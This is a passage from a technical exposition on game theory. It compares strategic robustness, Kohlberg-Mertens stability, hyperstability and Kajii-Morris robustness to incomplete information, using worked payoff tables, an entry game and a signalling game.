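The converse fails for the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game. Player 1 is indifferent when player 2 plays L with a total probability of 1/4. If player 2 trembles with probability 0.02, split equally between the columns, player 2 can keep that total by intending to play L with probability about 0.245, since 0.98 × 0.245 + 0.01 ≈ 1/4. The players can offset any other small tremble in the same way, so this equilibrium is KM-stable as a singleton. It is not strategically robust, because raising player 1's payoff at (T,L) changes the probability of L that makes player 1 indifferent.

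The same reasoning applies to matching pennies and every other equilibrium in which all players use all their strategies. The players adjust their intentions so that actual play doesn't change. But such an equilibrium need not be essential. In the three-player game by Solan and Solan, the even mixture is KM-stable on its own, although a small payoff change can remove it.

Pure equilibria can also be KM-stable without being robust. An example is (Out, L) in the game where player 1 chooses between Out and In, because L is the better reply when player 1 plays In by mistake, but a payoff error can make R better.

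In Nash's fourth example, slips leave the players' indifference untouched, so every profile is KM-stable alone, yet no profile is even essential.

The table gives the verdicts for the main finite games discussed so far, with tolerances in brackets.

| Game | Robust and KM-stable alone | Only KM-stable alone | KM-stable only together with others | In no KM-stable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's fourth example | – | every profile | – | – |
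| Nash's sixth example | (a, α) [1/2] | – | – | (b, β) |
| coordination game | (T,L) [3/2], (B,R) [1/2] | mixed | – | – |
| Candogan and colleagues' example | (B,B) [0.005] | – | – | – |
| matching pennies | – | mixed | – | – |
| Viossat's 3 × 3 game | (B,R) [1/2] | – | – | (T,L), (M,M) |
| Out or In, against L or R | – | (Out, L) | – | Out, if player 2 ever plays R |
| rows T, M, B | – | – | (T,L), (T,R) | T against a mixture |
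| matching pennies with exit | – | – | exit with q = 1/4 or 3/4 | exit with q in between |
| outside-option game | (L,l) [1/2] | – | – | Out |
| van Damme's game | (U,l) [1/2] | – | Out, at the ends of its two admissible pieces | Out, elsewhere |
| Solan and Solan's game | (a,a,a) [1/2] | even mixture | – | – |

### Points, sets and existence

Strategic robustness applies to a single equilibrium, while Kohlberg-Mertens stability applies to a set of equilibria. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean give a small game in which a set of equilibria is stable but no single equilibrium is. Both players always receive the same payoff, so each cell shows it once.

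| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

L weakly dominates C and R, so player 2 plays L under every tremble. Player 1 then prefers T if slips to C are more common than slips to R, and B if they are less common. The only KM-stable set is {(T,L), (B,L)}, and neither member is KM-stable alone. No equilibrium is strategically robust, because player 1 can switch rows without lowering their payoff when player 2 plays L. The set is still useful for predicting that player 2 plays L and both players get 1.

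KM-stable sets can be larger than this. Hillas, Vermeulen and Jansen (1996) construct a three-player game in which every KM-stable set contains a line segment of equilibria.

If a solution can be a set of equilibria, every finite game has one. As trembles shrink to zero, equilibria of the games with trembles approach equilibria of the original game, so the set of all equilibria withstands small trembles. Smaller closed sets may also withstand them. Any nested sequence of such sets has a non-empty intersection, because the sets are closed and bounded. Every neighbourhood of the intersection contains one of the sets, so the intersection also withstands small trembles. A minimal closed set that withstands small trembles therefore exists.

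Strategic robustness has no such fallback. If every equilibrium of a game involves mixing or a tie, none is robust, and grouping them together doesn't change that. Existence is much less of a problem in finite potential games. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean show that in an open and dense set of these games, a single pure profile maximises the potential. Any player's deviation from this profile lowers the potential and hence that player's payoff, so the profile is a strict equilibrium. The coordination game is a potential game with (T,L) as its only maximiser. (B,R) is also strict, so maximising the potential can leave out robust equilibria.

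### What each test allows to change

In a game with two players and 50 strategies each, a tremble is described by 100 numbers, because each player has one probability of slipping and 49 free probabilities for where the slips go. A payoff error can change all 5,000 payoffs independently. Trembles therefore produce only a small subset of the possible payoff changes, and they cannot break a tie between two strategies that always give a player the same payoff.

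In the following version of the coordination game, much depends on such a tie. The new row S gives player 1 the same payoffs as T but reverses player 2's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The set containing only (T,L) is KM-stable. Whatever slips player 2 makes, S never gives player 1 a higher payoff than T, and L remains player 2's best reply to T if slips are rare. But if player 1's payoff from S rises by 0.001 in both columns, player 1 never plays T. R is then player 2's best reply to anything player 1 might still play, and (B,R) is the only equilibrium. An analyst who relied on KM-stability here would miss that a tiny payoff error can reduce both players' payoffs from 3 to 1.

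(T,L) is not strategically robust in this game because of the tie. By the proof above, a strategically robust equilibrium of a finite game is safe against both small slips and small payoff errors.

### Duplicated strategies

Ties also arise when a table lists the same strategy twice, as when we add an exact copy of T to the coordination game. Strategic robustness can mislead in such cases.

| | L | R |
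|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **T′** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 now has no reason to prefer T to T′, so (T,L) is no longer strict. If the payoff from T′ against L rises to 3.001, T is no longer a best reply to L and (T,L) stops being an equilibrium. The same change removes every equilibrium in which player 1 mixes T and T′ against L, and a small bonus for T removes (T′,L), so none of these equilibria is strategically robust. (B,R) keeps its tolerance of 1/2 and is the only robust equilibrium of this table, although (T,L) had three times that tolerance in the original table.

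Adding the copy T′ changes nothing strategic, because player 2 earns the same from T and T′ and replies to both with L. The equilibria in which player 1 mixes T and T′ in any proportion and player 2 plays L form a segment. If every payoff changes by less than 3/2, B is still worse than both T and T′ against L, and L is still player 2's best reply to each. Whichever of T and T′ now gives player 1 more against L therefore forms an equilibrium with L. So the segment withstands the same error that (T,L) did before we added the copy.

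The hyperstable set is the whole segment, because an equivalent game can contain a row that duplicates any given mixture of T and T′, and a small bonus can favour that row. The two end points would be enough if we changed payoffs only in this table. Slips affect T and T′ equally, so KM-stability does not distinguish between them. Each point of the segment is KM-stable alone and corresponds to (T,L) once we merge the copies.

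The tolerance can also fall sharply without an exact copy of T. Suppose the new row plays T with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. Against L, player 1 earns 2.97 from it, only 0.03 less than from T, so the tolerance of (T,L) drops from 1.5 to 0.015. If an error of 0.02 makes the new row better than T, player 1 switches to it, but the probability of playing T falls by only one percentage point. Hyperstability allows for this shift, but it counts as a failure of strategic robustness.

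Removing duplicates before testing fixes this problem. A row is a duplicate if some mixture of the other rows gives both players the same payoffs in every column, which an analyst can check by solving linear equations. Removing either T′ or the 99-to-1 row restores the coordination game and its tolerance of 3/2. The row S stays in the table because it changes player 2's incentives and so is not a duplicate.

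The repaired test's guarantee depends on why the rows match. If T and T′ are two names for one action, their true payoffs must be equal, and (T,L) remains an equilibrium under any error below 3/2. If they are different actions that happen to have the same payoffs in the model, either may be better in the true game. The analyst can then still rely on player 1 choosing one of them and player 2 choosing L. In an estimated game, separate simulations of one policy under two names might give 3.02 and 2.98. The rows then no longer match exactly, so the analyst cannot detect the duplicate from the equations and has to merge the rows based on what they represent.

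### The case for each concept

Strategic robustness gives an analyst one profile and a number to compare with the likely error. Calculating the number uses a small part of the payoff table, while checking a KM-stable set can require finding equilibria for every small tremble. The number also distinguishes (T,L) from (B,R) in the coordination game, while KM-stability does not.

A strict equilibrium survives the deletion of weakly dominated strategies in any order. If a player deviates from it alone, they do strictly worse, so no other strategy can weakly dominate their equilibrium strategy. This remains true after other strategies are deleted.

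KM-stability is most useful when a game has no strict equilibrium or when the question is about equilibria that aren't strict. In matching pennies with the exit, it predicts that player 1 exits, whereas the test for strategic robustness rejects every equilibrium. KM-stability also gives a reason to prefer (Out, L) to (Out, R). Every member of a KM-stable set is a perfect equilibrium, because any member that wasn't needed for some sequence of trembles could be left out. As Hillas and Kohlberg explain, the perfect equilibria of a two-player game are exactly the admissible ones.

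An analyst worried about payoff errors can reasonably start by removing duplicate strategies, then look for strict equilibria and compare their tolerances with the size of the error. If none is robust enough, the tests for essential equilibria and nonzero index show whether some equilibrium must remain nearby. KM-stability alone is not enough to determine this, as the game with row S shows. It is appropriate when the payoffs are reliable but the players' behaviour is not.

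### Infinite action sets

Kohlberg and Mertens defined their concepts for finite games. *Strategically Stable Equilibria in Games with Infinitely Many Pure Strategies* (Al-Najjar 1992, published as an article in 1995) extended KM-stability to games with infinitely many actions. A tremble can no longer give every action positive probability, since there may be too many actions. In the definition as stated in *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable* (Norman 2018), each player must instead give at least a certain small probability to every open set of actions. For example, a firm that can produce between 0 and 2 units might have to spread one percent of its probability evenly over that range. The rest of the definition is unchanged.

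Al-Najjar proved that KM-stable sets exist if the action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. Existence can fail if payoffs are discontinuous. In an example by Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean, player 1 picks either 1 or a number from the sequence 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, ..., and player 2 picks a number from 0 to 1. If player 2 picks 0, both earn player 1's number. If player 2 picks anything else, both earn 0 if player 1 picked 1, and 1/2 otherwise. The only equilibrium is (1, 0). But if player 2 might tremble away from 0, player 1 wants to be as close to 1 as possible without picking 1, so player 1 has no best choice. No game with trembles has an equilibrium, so the original game has no KM-stable set.

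Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean prove that this cannot happen in a potential game whose potential is upper semicontinuous. In such a game, the set of profiles that maximise the potential contains a KM-stable set of pure equilibria. In one of their examples, two agents each invest in projects A and B, and agent 1's investment in A earns its full return only if total investment in A reaches a threshold. The potential is highest when both put 3/4 of their wealth into A or both put 3/4 into B. The first profile is not a perfect equilibrium, because agent 1 does better with B given the risk that agent 2 mistakenly invests too little in A. In *On equilibrium refinements in supermodular games* (2015), they also find stable sets of pure equilibria in a class of games where raising one player's action makes the others more willing to raise theirs. They warn that perfect equilibria of such games can contain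 weakly dominated actions even when payoffs are continuous, whereas perfection rules out such actions in finite two-player games.

In a typical continuous game, every equilibrium is KM-stable on its own, so sets of equilibria are unnecessary. Zhou, Yu and Xiang (2007), in *Essential stability in games with infinitely many pure strategies*, prove that in almost all games with compact action sets and continuous payoffs, every mixed-strategy equilibrium is essential. "Almost all" has the same topological meaning as it did earlier for finite games. According to Correa and Torres-Martínez (2012), in *Essential stability for large generalized games*, Zhou and colleagues also compare essential equilibria with strategic stability. Carbonell-Nicolau's 2011 article explains a link between the two concepts. Trembles turn a continuous game into another continuous game with nearly the same payoffs, so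 an essential equilibrium has an equilibrium close to it under every small tremble and is therefore KM-stable.

Showing that an essential equilibrium is KM-stable is harder when payoffs are discontinuous. An equilibrium may be essential only relative to a particular class of games, and Carbonell-Nicolau (2014), in *On essential, (strictly) perfect equilibria*, shows that trembles can turn a game in the class into one outside it. His 2011 article identifies a narrower class whose games stay in the class after any tremble, and proves that in typical games of this class the KM-stable sets are exactly the sets containing a single equilibrium.

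Norman applies Al-Najjar's definition to infinitely repeated games. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which both earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player 0. Mutual defection is strict in a single round, with a tolerance of 1/2. But if the players care only about their long-run average payoff, endless mutual defection is not KM-stable. A player can try cooperating for a while without lowering their average, and under some trembles the other player reciprocates. So an equilibrium can be strict in one round but not when it is repeated endlessly.

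These extensions cover essential equilibria and trembles, and most predate strategic robustness by a decade or more. Lotidis and colleagues mention Kohlberg and Mertens as background to their own definition but give no theorem comparing the two concepts in continuous games. Some of the comparison follows from the tolerances worked out earlier.

Suppose x\* has a positive global tolerance, as every strategically robust equilibrium does if payoffs are concave in each player's own action. Let s be the probability that at least one player slips, and let V be the largest size of any player's payoff gradient. Replacing payoffs by their expected values after slips changes each player's gradient by at most 2sV. If 2sV is below the global tolerance, no player gains by deviating from x\* to another action. No player gains from a mixed deviation either, because its payoff is an average of the payoffs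 from its actions. Hence x\* is KM-stable on its own. For the two producers with a capacity of 2 units each, the tolerance is 3 and no gradient exceeds 9, so (2, 2) remains an equilibrium whenever s is below 1/6.

The implication fails without concavity, because strategic robustness in Lotidis and colleagues' sense is local. Let two players choose x and y between 0 and 1, with payoffs (2x − 1)² + xy for player 1 and −y for player 2. At (0, 0) the gradients are −4 and −1, so the equilibrium is strategically robust. It is also a global equilibrium, since player 1 earns at most 1 when y = 0, from either x = 0 or x = 1. But any tremble by player 2 raises the average of y above 0. If the average rises to 0.005, for example, player 1 earns 1.005 from x = 1 and still only 1 from x = 0. Player 1 therefore strictly prefers x = 1 to x = 0 under every tremble, so (0, 0) belongs to no KM-stable set.

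The converse fails even with concave payoffs. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean consider two players who choose numbers between −1 and 1 and both earn −(x₁² + x₂²). The profile (0, 0) is the only maximiser of the potential, and by their theorem the set {(0, 0)} is KM-stable. However, each player's payoff gradient is zero at this profile, so adding 0.01x₁ to player 1's payoff moves that player's best choice from 0 to 0.005.

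## Games played in stages

Games played in stages systematically produce ties in their payoff tables, even without coincidences or copied strategies, because players make plans for situations that may never arise.

A game tree describes a game played in stages. It shows the order of the decisions, who makes each one and what that player knows at the time. It also gives every player's payoff at each possible ending, called the final payoffs. In the following tree, an entrant decides whether to enter a market, and an incumbent then decides how to respond. The entrant's payoff is listed first.

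```
Entrant ----- Out ------------------>  0, 2
   |
   | In
   v
Incumbent --- Accommodate ---------->  1, 1
   |
   +--------- Fight ---------------->  -1, -1
```

A pure strategy in a game tree names an action for every decision the player might face, including decisions that play never reaches. To turn the tree into a payoff table, we follow each combination of strategies to its ending and copy the final payoffs into the matching cell. If the game involves chance, we average the payoffs over the possible endings.

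| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Out ends the game whatever the incumbent plans, so both cells of the top row have the same payoffs. (In, Accommodate) is a strict equilibrium. The smallest loss from deviating is 1, so its tolerance is 1/2. If the incumbent fights with probability f, In gives the entrant 1 − 2f, so Out is a best reply whenever f is at least 1/2. The equilibria in which the entrant stays out form a second component, with (Out, Fight) at one end. (Out, Fight) rests on an empty threat, because the incumbent would do better by accommodating if the entrant came in.

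### Ties from unreached decisions

(Out, Fight) fails the test for strategic robustness because the incumbent gets 2 from either plan. The same thing happens in any tree when the other players' moves keep play from reaching one of a player's decisions. If that player changes only the plan for this decision, play follows the same path and the player's payoff stays the same, so the equilibrium is not strict.

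Decisions that a player's own earlier moves rule out are less of a problem. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987) point out in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* that plans differing only at such a decision are equivalent, since they give everyone the same payoffs whatever the opponents do. In matching pennies with the exit, "exit, but show heads after staying" and "exit, but show tails after staying" have identical rows of payoffs, so an analyst can merge them before testing. Accommodate and Fight cannot be merged this way, because their payoffs differ if the entrant comes in.

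Even after merging duplicate strategies, an equilibrium can be strict only if play reaches every decision that matters to anyone's payoff, except decisions that a player has ruled out for themselves through their own earlier moves alone. This condition is demanding. In one of the game trees that Fudenberg and colleagues discuss, no equilibrium is strict, even after any small change to the final payoffs.

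It also explains why the theorem that almost all finite games have only essential equilibria is of little help here. The theorem is about typical payoff tables, and game trees rarely produce them. The entry game's table has eight entries but only six final payoffs to fill them, so the two cells in its top row are always identical. Fudenberg and colleagues remark that in most payoff tables every equilibrium passes the standard refinements, but game theorists developed those refinements mainly for tables that come from trees.

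### Changing the table or only the final payoffs

Lotidis and colleagues' definition lets each entry in a finite game's payoff table change separately, even if the original game tree could not produce the resulting table. For example, if the incumbent's payoff at (Out, Accommodate) rises from 2 to 2.001, Accommodate is better than Fight against both Out and In. The incumbent then always accommodates, so the entrant comes in and no equilibrium with Out remains.

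If the payoff at (Out, Fight) rises to 2.001 instead, (Out, Fight) becomes strict. Fudenberg and colleagues show that every pure equilibrium is strict in some table as close as one likes to the original, because adding a small amount to every player's payoff at the equilibrium makes it strict. They can extend this to mixed equilibria by adding the mixture to the table as a strategy and raising its payoff, but they concede that this is "an artificial device of little content". An analyst who doubts each payoff separately can therefore neither rely on (Out, Fight) nor rule it out.

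Neither change is possible if only the final payoffs can vary. Out leads to a single ending, so if the incumbent's payoff there is really 2.001, it is 2.001 under both plans. The tie remains, and the incumbent has no reason to change its plan. Only the entrant could upset the equilibrium. It gets 0 from Out and −1 from In, so it still prefers Out as long as every final payoff changes by less than 1/2. By this standard, the equilibrium with the empty threat withstands exactly as much error as (In, Accommodate).

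The calculation works for any finite tree. An equilibrium remains an equilibrium under every small enough change in the final payoffs exactly when each deviation either leaves the probabilities of all endings unchanged or lowers the deviator's payoff. Suppose a deviation moves a total probability w from some endings to others and lowers the deviator's payoff by ℓ. If no final payoff changes by more than τ, this loss changes by at most 2wτ. The tolerance for final payoffs is therefore the smallest value of ℓ/(2w) over all pure deviations that change the probabilities of the endings.

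Every equilibrium with mixing fails the ordinary test, but some pass this one. If the incumbent would fight with probability 0.75, entering lowers the entrant's expected payoff by 0.5, so the equilibrium withstands any error below 0.25 in the final payoffs. The tolerance falls to zero when the probability of a fight is 1/2, because the entrant is then indifferent.

The two cells in the top row differ if the incumbent's payoff depends on a plan it never carries out. For example, being ready to fight may require spare capacity that costs 0.001 even when nobody enters. (Out, Fight) is then no longer an equilibrium, but the tree has also left out the decision whether to maintain that capacity. If the two cells differ only because of noise in separate simulations, the analyst should pool the simulations and enter one number in both.

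### Why stability rejects the threat

Kohlberg-Mertens stability rules out (Out, Fight) even if the final payoffs are exactly as specified, because Accommodate weakly dominates Fight. If the entrant plays In by mistake with probability δ, the incumbent gets 2 − δ from Accommodate and 2 − 3δ from Fight. The incumbent therefore fights only by mistake, and the entrant prefers In. No equilibrium with Out belongs to a KM-stable set.

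These slips make the incumbent's two payoffs against Out differ, which no change in the final payoffs can do. The earlier proof that every strategically robust equilibrium is KM-stable relied on strictness, and it fails if "robust" means only that an equilibrium survives changes in the final payoffs. The component with Out has index 0, because the indices sum to +1 and (In, Accommodate) has index +1. Yet the component contains an equilibrium that withstands every final-payoff error below 1/2. Likewise, in the outside-option game, (Out, r) withstands final-payoff errors as large as (L, l) does, although (Out, r) is not KM-stable.

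Fudenberg and colleagues argue that an analyst who can reject an equilibrium in a model, but not in models arbitrarily close to it, should reconsider the rejection. In the entry game, small errors in the payoffs give no reason to do so, provided that both firms know the true payoffs. Once the entrant is in, accommodating gives the incumbent a payoff 2 higher than fighting, so Fight remains weakly dominated as long as each final payoff is accurate to within 1.

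### A signalling game with no robust equilibrium

Kohlberg and Mertens credit the next example to David Kreps. A sender is Weak with probability 0.1 and Strong with probability 0.9. The sender learns its type and then sends a weak or a strong signal. A receiver, who sees only the signal, decides whether to fight. The sender loses 1 for a false signal and 2 if the receiver fights. Let the receiver earn 1 for fighting a Weak sender or leaving a Strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The receiver then fights whenever the sender is more likely to be Weak than Strong, given the signal.

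The two types cannot both tell the truth in equilibrium. If they did, the receiver would fight after a weak signal, and a Weak sender would rather lose 1 by lying than 2 in a fight. Checking the other possibilities shows that both types send the same signal in every equilibrium. The receiver then learns nothing from the signal and doesn't fight, because the sender is probably Strong. The equilibria form two components.

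| Signal from both types | Weak sender's payoff | Strong sender's payoff | Receiver's plan for the other signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | −1 | 0 | fight with probability at least 1/2 |
| weak | 0 | −1 | fight with probability at least 1/2 |

In each component, one type lies. Telling the truth would raise this type's payoff by 1 but risk a fight, which would lower it by 2, so lying is worthwhile if the probability of that fight is at least 1/2.

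Neither component contains a strategically robust equilibrium, because the receiver's response to the unsent signal is a decision left unreached by the sender's choice. If both types send the strong signal, for instance, the receiver gets 0.9 whether it never fights or plans to fight only after a weak signal. If we add 0.001 to the receiver's payoff from never fighting in that row of the table, the receiver no longer has a reason to plan a fight. A Weak sender would then rather send the weak signal, so no profile in the component is still an equilibrium.

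If only the final payoffs can vary, each component contains equilibria that survive, and the best tolerance in both is 0.4. An equilibrium reaches this tolerance when the receiver is certain to fight after the unsent signal. The lying type then gets −1 and would get −2 by telling the truth, so lying stays optimal for errors below 1/2. After the signal that both types send, the receiver gets 0.9 from not fighting and 0.1 from fighting, so not fighting stays optimal for errors below 0.4. The tolerance therefore gives no reason to prefer the component where both types send the strong signal or the one where both send the weak signal.

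This calculation takes the probabilities of the two types as known. Fudenberg and colleagues make the same assumption and note that it loses no generality if there is no doubt about which chance events are possible, because one can rewrite an error in probabilities as an error in payoffs. For example, raising the probability that the sender is Weak from 0.1 to 0.12 has the same effect as multiplying all payoffs after a Weak draw by 1.2 and all payoffs after a Strong draw by about 0.98.

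### How stability chooses a signal

The deletion rules for KM-stable sets rule out the component in which both types send the weak signal. A Weak sender gets 0 there and could get at most −1 from the strong signal. Plans in which a Weak sender uses the strong signal are therefore inferior replies at every equilibrium in the component, so we can delete them. Fighting after the strong signal is then weakly dominated for the receiver, because only a Strong sender can send it. Once we also delete the receiver's plans to fight after the strong signal, a Strong sender gets 0 from that signal and −1 from the weak one. No equilibrium in the component is left, so it contains no KM-stable set.

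When both types send the strong signal, the Strong sender already gets 0. This time we delete the plans in which a Strong sender uses the weak signal. Only a Weak sender can then send the weak signal, so the receiver should fight after seeing it. A Weak sender then gets −2 from telling the truth and −1 from lying, so it keeps lying. This component passes the test, and since some component must contain a KM-stable set, this one does.

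Trembles show why the two cases differ. Suppose both types should send the strong signal, but each sends the weak one by mistake 1 percent of the time. These mistakes come from a Strong sender with probability 0.009 and from a Weak one with probability 0.001, so the receiver prefers not to fight after a weak signal. But a Weak sender gains from sending the weak signal if the receiver doesn't fight, and can send it deliberately until it does so 9 percent of the time, including mistakes. Weak signals then come equally often from both types. The receiver is indifferent and can fight half the time, which leaves a Weak sender indifferent too. If a Weak sender slips more than nine times as often as a Strong one, the receiver fights. Apart from small adjustments for the receiver's own slips, there is therefore an equilibrium near the component for every small tremble. The KM-stable set consists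 of the equilibria in which the receiver would fight after a weak signal with probability 1/2 or 1.

Now suppose both types are supposed to send the weak signal, and each sends the strong one by mistake 1 percent of the time. Again most mistakes come from Strong senders, so the receiver doesn't want to fight after seeing the strong signal. This time Weak senders won't offset those mistakes by sending the strong signal deliberately, because they would give up a payoff of 0 for at most −1. Strong senders then choose the strong signal. An equilibrium remains near this component only if Weak senders make this mistake at least nine times as often as Strong ones.

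The two components also respond differently to changes in the payoff table. Suppose never fighting earns the receiver an extra 0.001 against two strong signals. A Weak sender can offset this bonus by telling the truth about 1 percent of the time, with the receiver fighting half the time after a weak signal. This creates a new equilibrium near the old ones, which no longer exist. Adding the same bonus to the row with two weak signals removes the whole component with weak signals, because no sender will offset it. That component has index 0, so the one with strong signals has index +1 and is hyperstable, even though none of its points is robust.

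### Reporting a result for a tree

An analyst should begin by stating which payoffs may be wrong. If the uncertainty is about the value of each ending, the analyst should vary only the final payoffs, and table cells that lead to the same ending must have equal payoffs. If having a plan affects a player's payoff even when the plan is never carried out, the analyst should either add the missing decision to the tree or let the table entries vary separately.

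When behaviour off the path of play can vary freely, it makes more sense to judge outcomes than individual equilibria. An outcome is a probability distribution over the game's possible endings. Govindan and Wilson note that for generic final payoffs, a game tree has only finitely many equilibrium outcomes, although it may have infinitely many equilibria. The entry game and the signalling game each have two equilibrium outcomes.

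For each outcome, the analyst can then state what the players must expect at the unreached decisions. If the final payoffs may be off by up to τ, the entrant is certain to stay out only if it expects a fight with probability at least 1/2 + τ. With errors of up to 0.1, the minimum probability is 0.6. This is more informative than a verdict on (Out, Fight) because it shows that the forecast depends on a response nobody will observe if the forecast is right.

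A tolerance for final payoffs cannot show whether that expectation of a fight is reasonable. In the entry game, dominance counts against it because the incumbent has no reason to fight once the entrant is in. In the signalling game, stability supports the forecast that both types send the strong signal and the receiver doesn't fight. The analyst doesn't need to specify the exact probability of a fight after a weak signal, which can be anywhere between 1/2 and 1.

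## Perturbing beliefs instead of payoffs

The tests so far allow for an analyst who has the payoffs slightly wrong, but they assume that the players have them right and that everyone knows this. In the coordination game, (B,R) is strict and has a tolerance of 1/2, so it remains an equilibrium under small payoff errors. But if players can be unsure of each other's payoffs, even a 1% chance that player 2 has unusual payoffs can be enough to stop both players from ever choosing it.

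### Errors that are rare but large

Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, ask which equilibria survive this kind of doubt. They compare the original game with games of incomplete information, in which chance picks a state of the world, with probabilities the players agree on in advance, and each player learns something about the state before acting. In the working-paper version, Kajii and Morris (1995) call such a game an ε-elaboration if it has the original players and actions and if, with probability 1 − ε, all players know that their own payoffs are the original ones. In the remaining cases the payoffs can be anything.

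An equilibrium is robust to incomplete information if for every δ > 0 there is an ε̄ > 0 such that every ε-elaboration with ε ≤ ε̄ has an equilibrium in which the probability of each combination of actions, averaged over the states, is within δ of its probability in the original equilibrium. Unlike a bound on payoff distance, which limits the size of errors, this definition limits only how often they occur.

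Some later articles shorten the name to "KM-robust", after Kajii and Morris. The property is different from the KM-stability of Kohlberg and Mertens.

### How (B,R) unravels

Kajii and Morris give a chain of beliefs for a coordination game whose two pure equilibria pay the same, and it also works against (B,R). The states are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and state k has probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ. In state 0, player 2 has unusual payoffs that make L the best choice whatever player 1 does. In every other state, both players have the payoffs of the coordination game. With ε = 0.01, the chain begins like this:

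| State | Probability | Player 1 learns | Player 2 learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 0.0098 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 0.0097 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |

Suppose player 1 learns that the state is 0 or 1. State 0 is slightly more likely, with probability 0.5025, and player 2 plays L there. Player 1 prefers T when L has probability above 1/4, so player 1 plays T. Next, suppose player 2 learns that the state is 1 or 2. State 1 is slightly more likely, and player 1 plays T there, so player 2 plays L. The same reasoning applies when player 1 learns that the state is 2 or 3, and it continues through all later pairs of states.

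In the only equilibrium of this elaboration, the players therefore choose T and L in every state, although their payoffs are the ordinary ones 99 percent of the time. The argument works for any positive ε, so (B,R) is not robust to incomplete information.

In state 2, both players know that both have ordinary payoffs. But player 2 cannot rule out state 1, where player 1 cannot rule out state 0. This uncertainty about what player 1 knows is enough to make player 2 choose L.

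The chain can be short. A probability just above 1/4 is enough to make a player switch, so each state can be almost three times as likely as the one before. If each is 2.9 times as likely, a chain of ten states removes (B,R) completely, even though state 0 has a probability of only about 1 in 22,000.

### p-dominance

The same chain does not work against (T,L). If player 2 always plays R in state 0, a player 1 who learns that the state is 0 or 1 expects R with probability 0.5025 from state 0 alone, but prefers B only if the total probability of R is above 3/4. Player 1 can therefore keep playing T, so the chain stops at the first step.

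Kajii and Morris express this difference through p-dominance, an earlier concept from Morris, Rob and Shin. A pure profile is p-dominant, for a list of probabilities p₁, ..., pₙ, if each player i's action is a best reply whenever i believes that the others will follow the profile with probability at least pᵢ, whatever they might do otherwise. Every pure equilibrium is p-dominant when all the probabilities equal 1, so the informative probabilities are the smallest ones that satisfy the condition.

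At (T,L), a player who expects the other to follow with probability p earns 3p by following and 1 − p by deviating, so following is optimal only if p is at least 1/4. At (B,R), following earns p and deviating earns 3(1 − p), so p must be at least 3/4. The same numbers give the earlier limits on how often players can slip.

Kajii and Morris prove that a p-dominant equilibrium is robust to incomplete information if the players' probabilities sum to less than 1. The sum is 1/2 for (T,L), which is therefore robust, and 3/2 for (B,R). The condition is only sufficient, so this sum does not rule out (B,R), but the chain shows that (B,R) is not robust. Oyama's lecture slides *Robustness to Incomplete Information* (2023) include a short proof that if an equilibrium satisfies a strict version of the condition, no other equilibrium is robust. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is therefore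 not robust either.

The proof of the sufficient condition has two steps. Call an event common p-belief if each player i gives it probability at least pᵢ, each gives probability at least pᵢ to everyone believing it in this sense, and so on. Wherever it is common p-belief that payoffs are ordinary, the players can all follow the p-dominant profile, since each expects the others to do so with high enough probability. The second step shows that this happens often. If payoffs are ordinary with probability 1 − ε, they are common p-belief with probability at least

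1 − ε · (1 − min pᵢ) / (1 − Σpᵢ).

For (T,L) the fraction is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, so with ε = 0.01, players in some equilibrium choose (T,L) at least 98.5 percent of the time. A player who needs a probability of only 1/4 is lost only if they assign a probability above 3/4 to the states already lost. Each link of the chain can therefore add at most a third of the previous link's probability, and 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ... = 1.5. For (B,R), each link can add up to three times the previous link's probability, so the sum has no limit. With two players, the sum is finite exactly when p₁ + p₂ is below 1.

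The tolerance of (B,R) depends only on the loss of 1 from deviating alone, while its p also depends on the 3 that a player could get at (T,L). If the payoff at (T,L) were 0.9 instead of 3, the tolerance of (B,R) would still be 1/2, but its p would fall to about 0.47 and it would pass. The guarantee would be weak, though, because the fraction in the formula would be 10. With a 1 percent chance of unusual payoffs, (B,R) would be guaranteed only 90 percent of the time.

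The second step also depends on the players having the same prior. Kajii and Morris give an example with different priors in which both players are initially almost certain of an event, yet the event is never common p-belief, even for small p.

### Mixed equilibria and games with no robust equilibrium

In a typical game with two players and two actions each, exactly one equilibrium is robust to incomplete information. If there is only one pure equilibrium, it is robust. If there are two, the risk-dominant one is robust. Each player is willing to play their part in it if they believe the other will do the same with at least some minimum probability, and the two players' minimums sum to less than 1. If there is no pure equilibrium, the mixed equilibrium is robust.

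Matching pennies therefore passes, although its equilibrium is not strategically robust. But in each state the players may behave very differently from the original equilibrium. Suppose player 2 always shows heads in state 0 of the chain. The players then cycle through the four combinations of heads and tails as the state number rises, and neither ever randomises. With ε = 0.01, each combination has an overall probability between 0.246 and 0.254, so an observer who sees only the frequencies would think both players were tossing fair coins.

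The averages are close to the equilibrium probabilities because equilibrium play in any ε-elaboration is approximately a correlated equilibrium of the original game. A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of actions from which no player wants to deviate after learning only their own action. Matching pennies has only one correlated equilibrium, and Kajii and Morris prove that when a game has a unique correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is robust.

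A unique Nash equilibrium is not enough, even if it is strict. In one example, three players are arranged in a circle, and each is assigned the next player as an opponent. Each player chooses heads, tails or a safe action that pays 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails wins 1 if the opponent chooses the other side of the coin, loses 1 if the opponent chooses the same side, and gets 0 if the opponent plays safe. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe. Its tolerance is 1/8, and because it is unique, its index is +1 and it is hyperstable.

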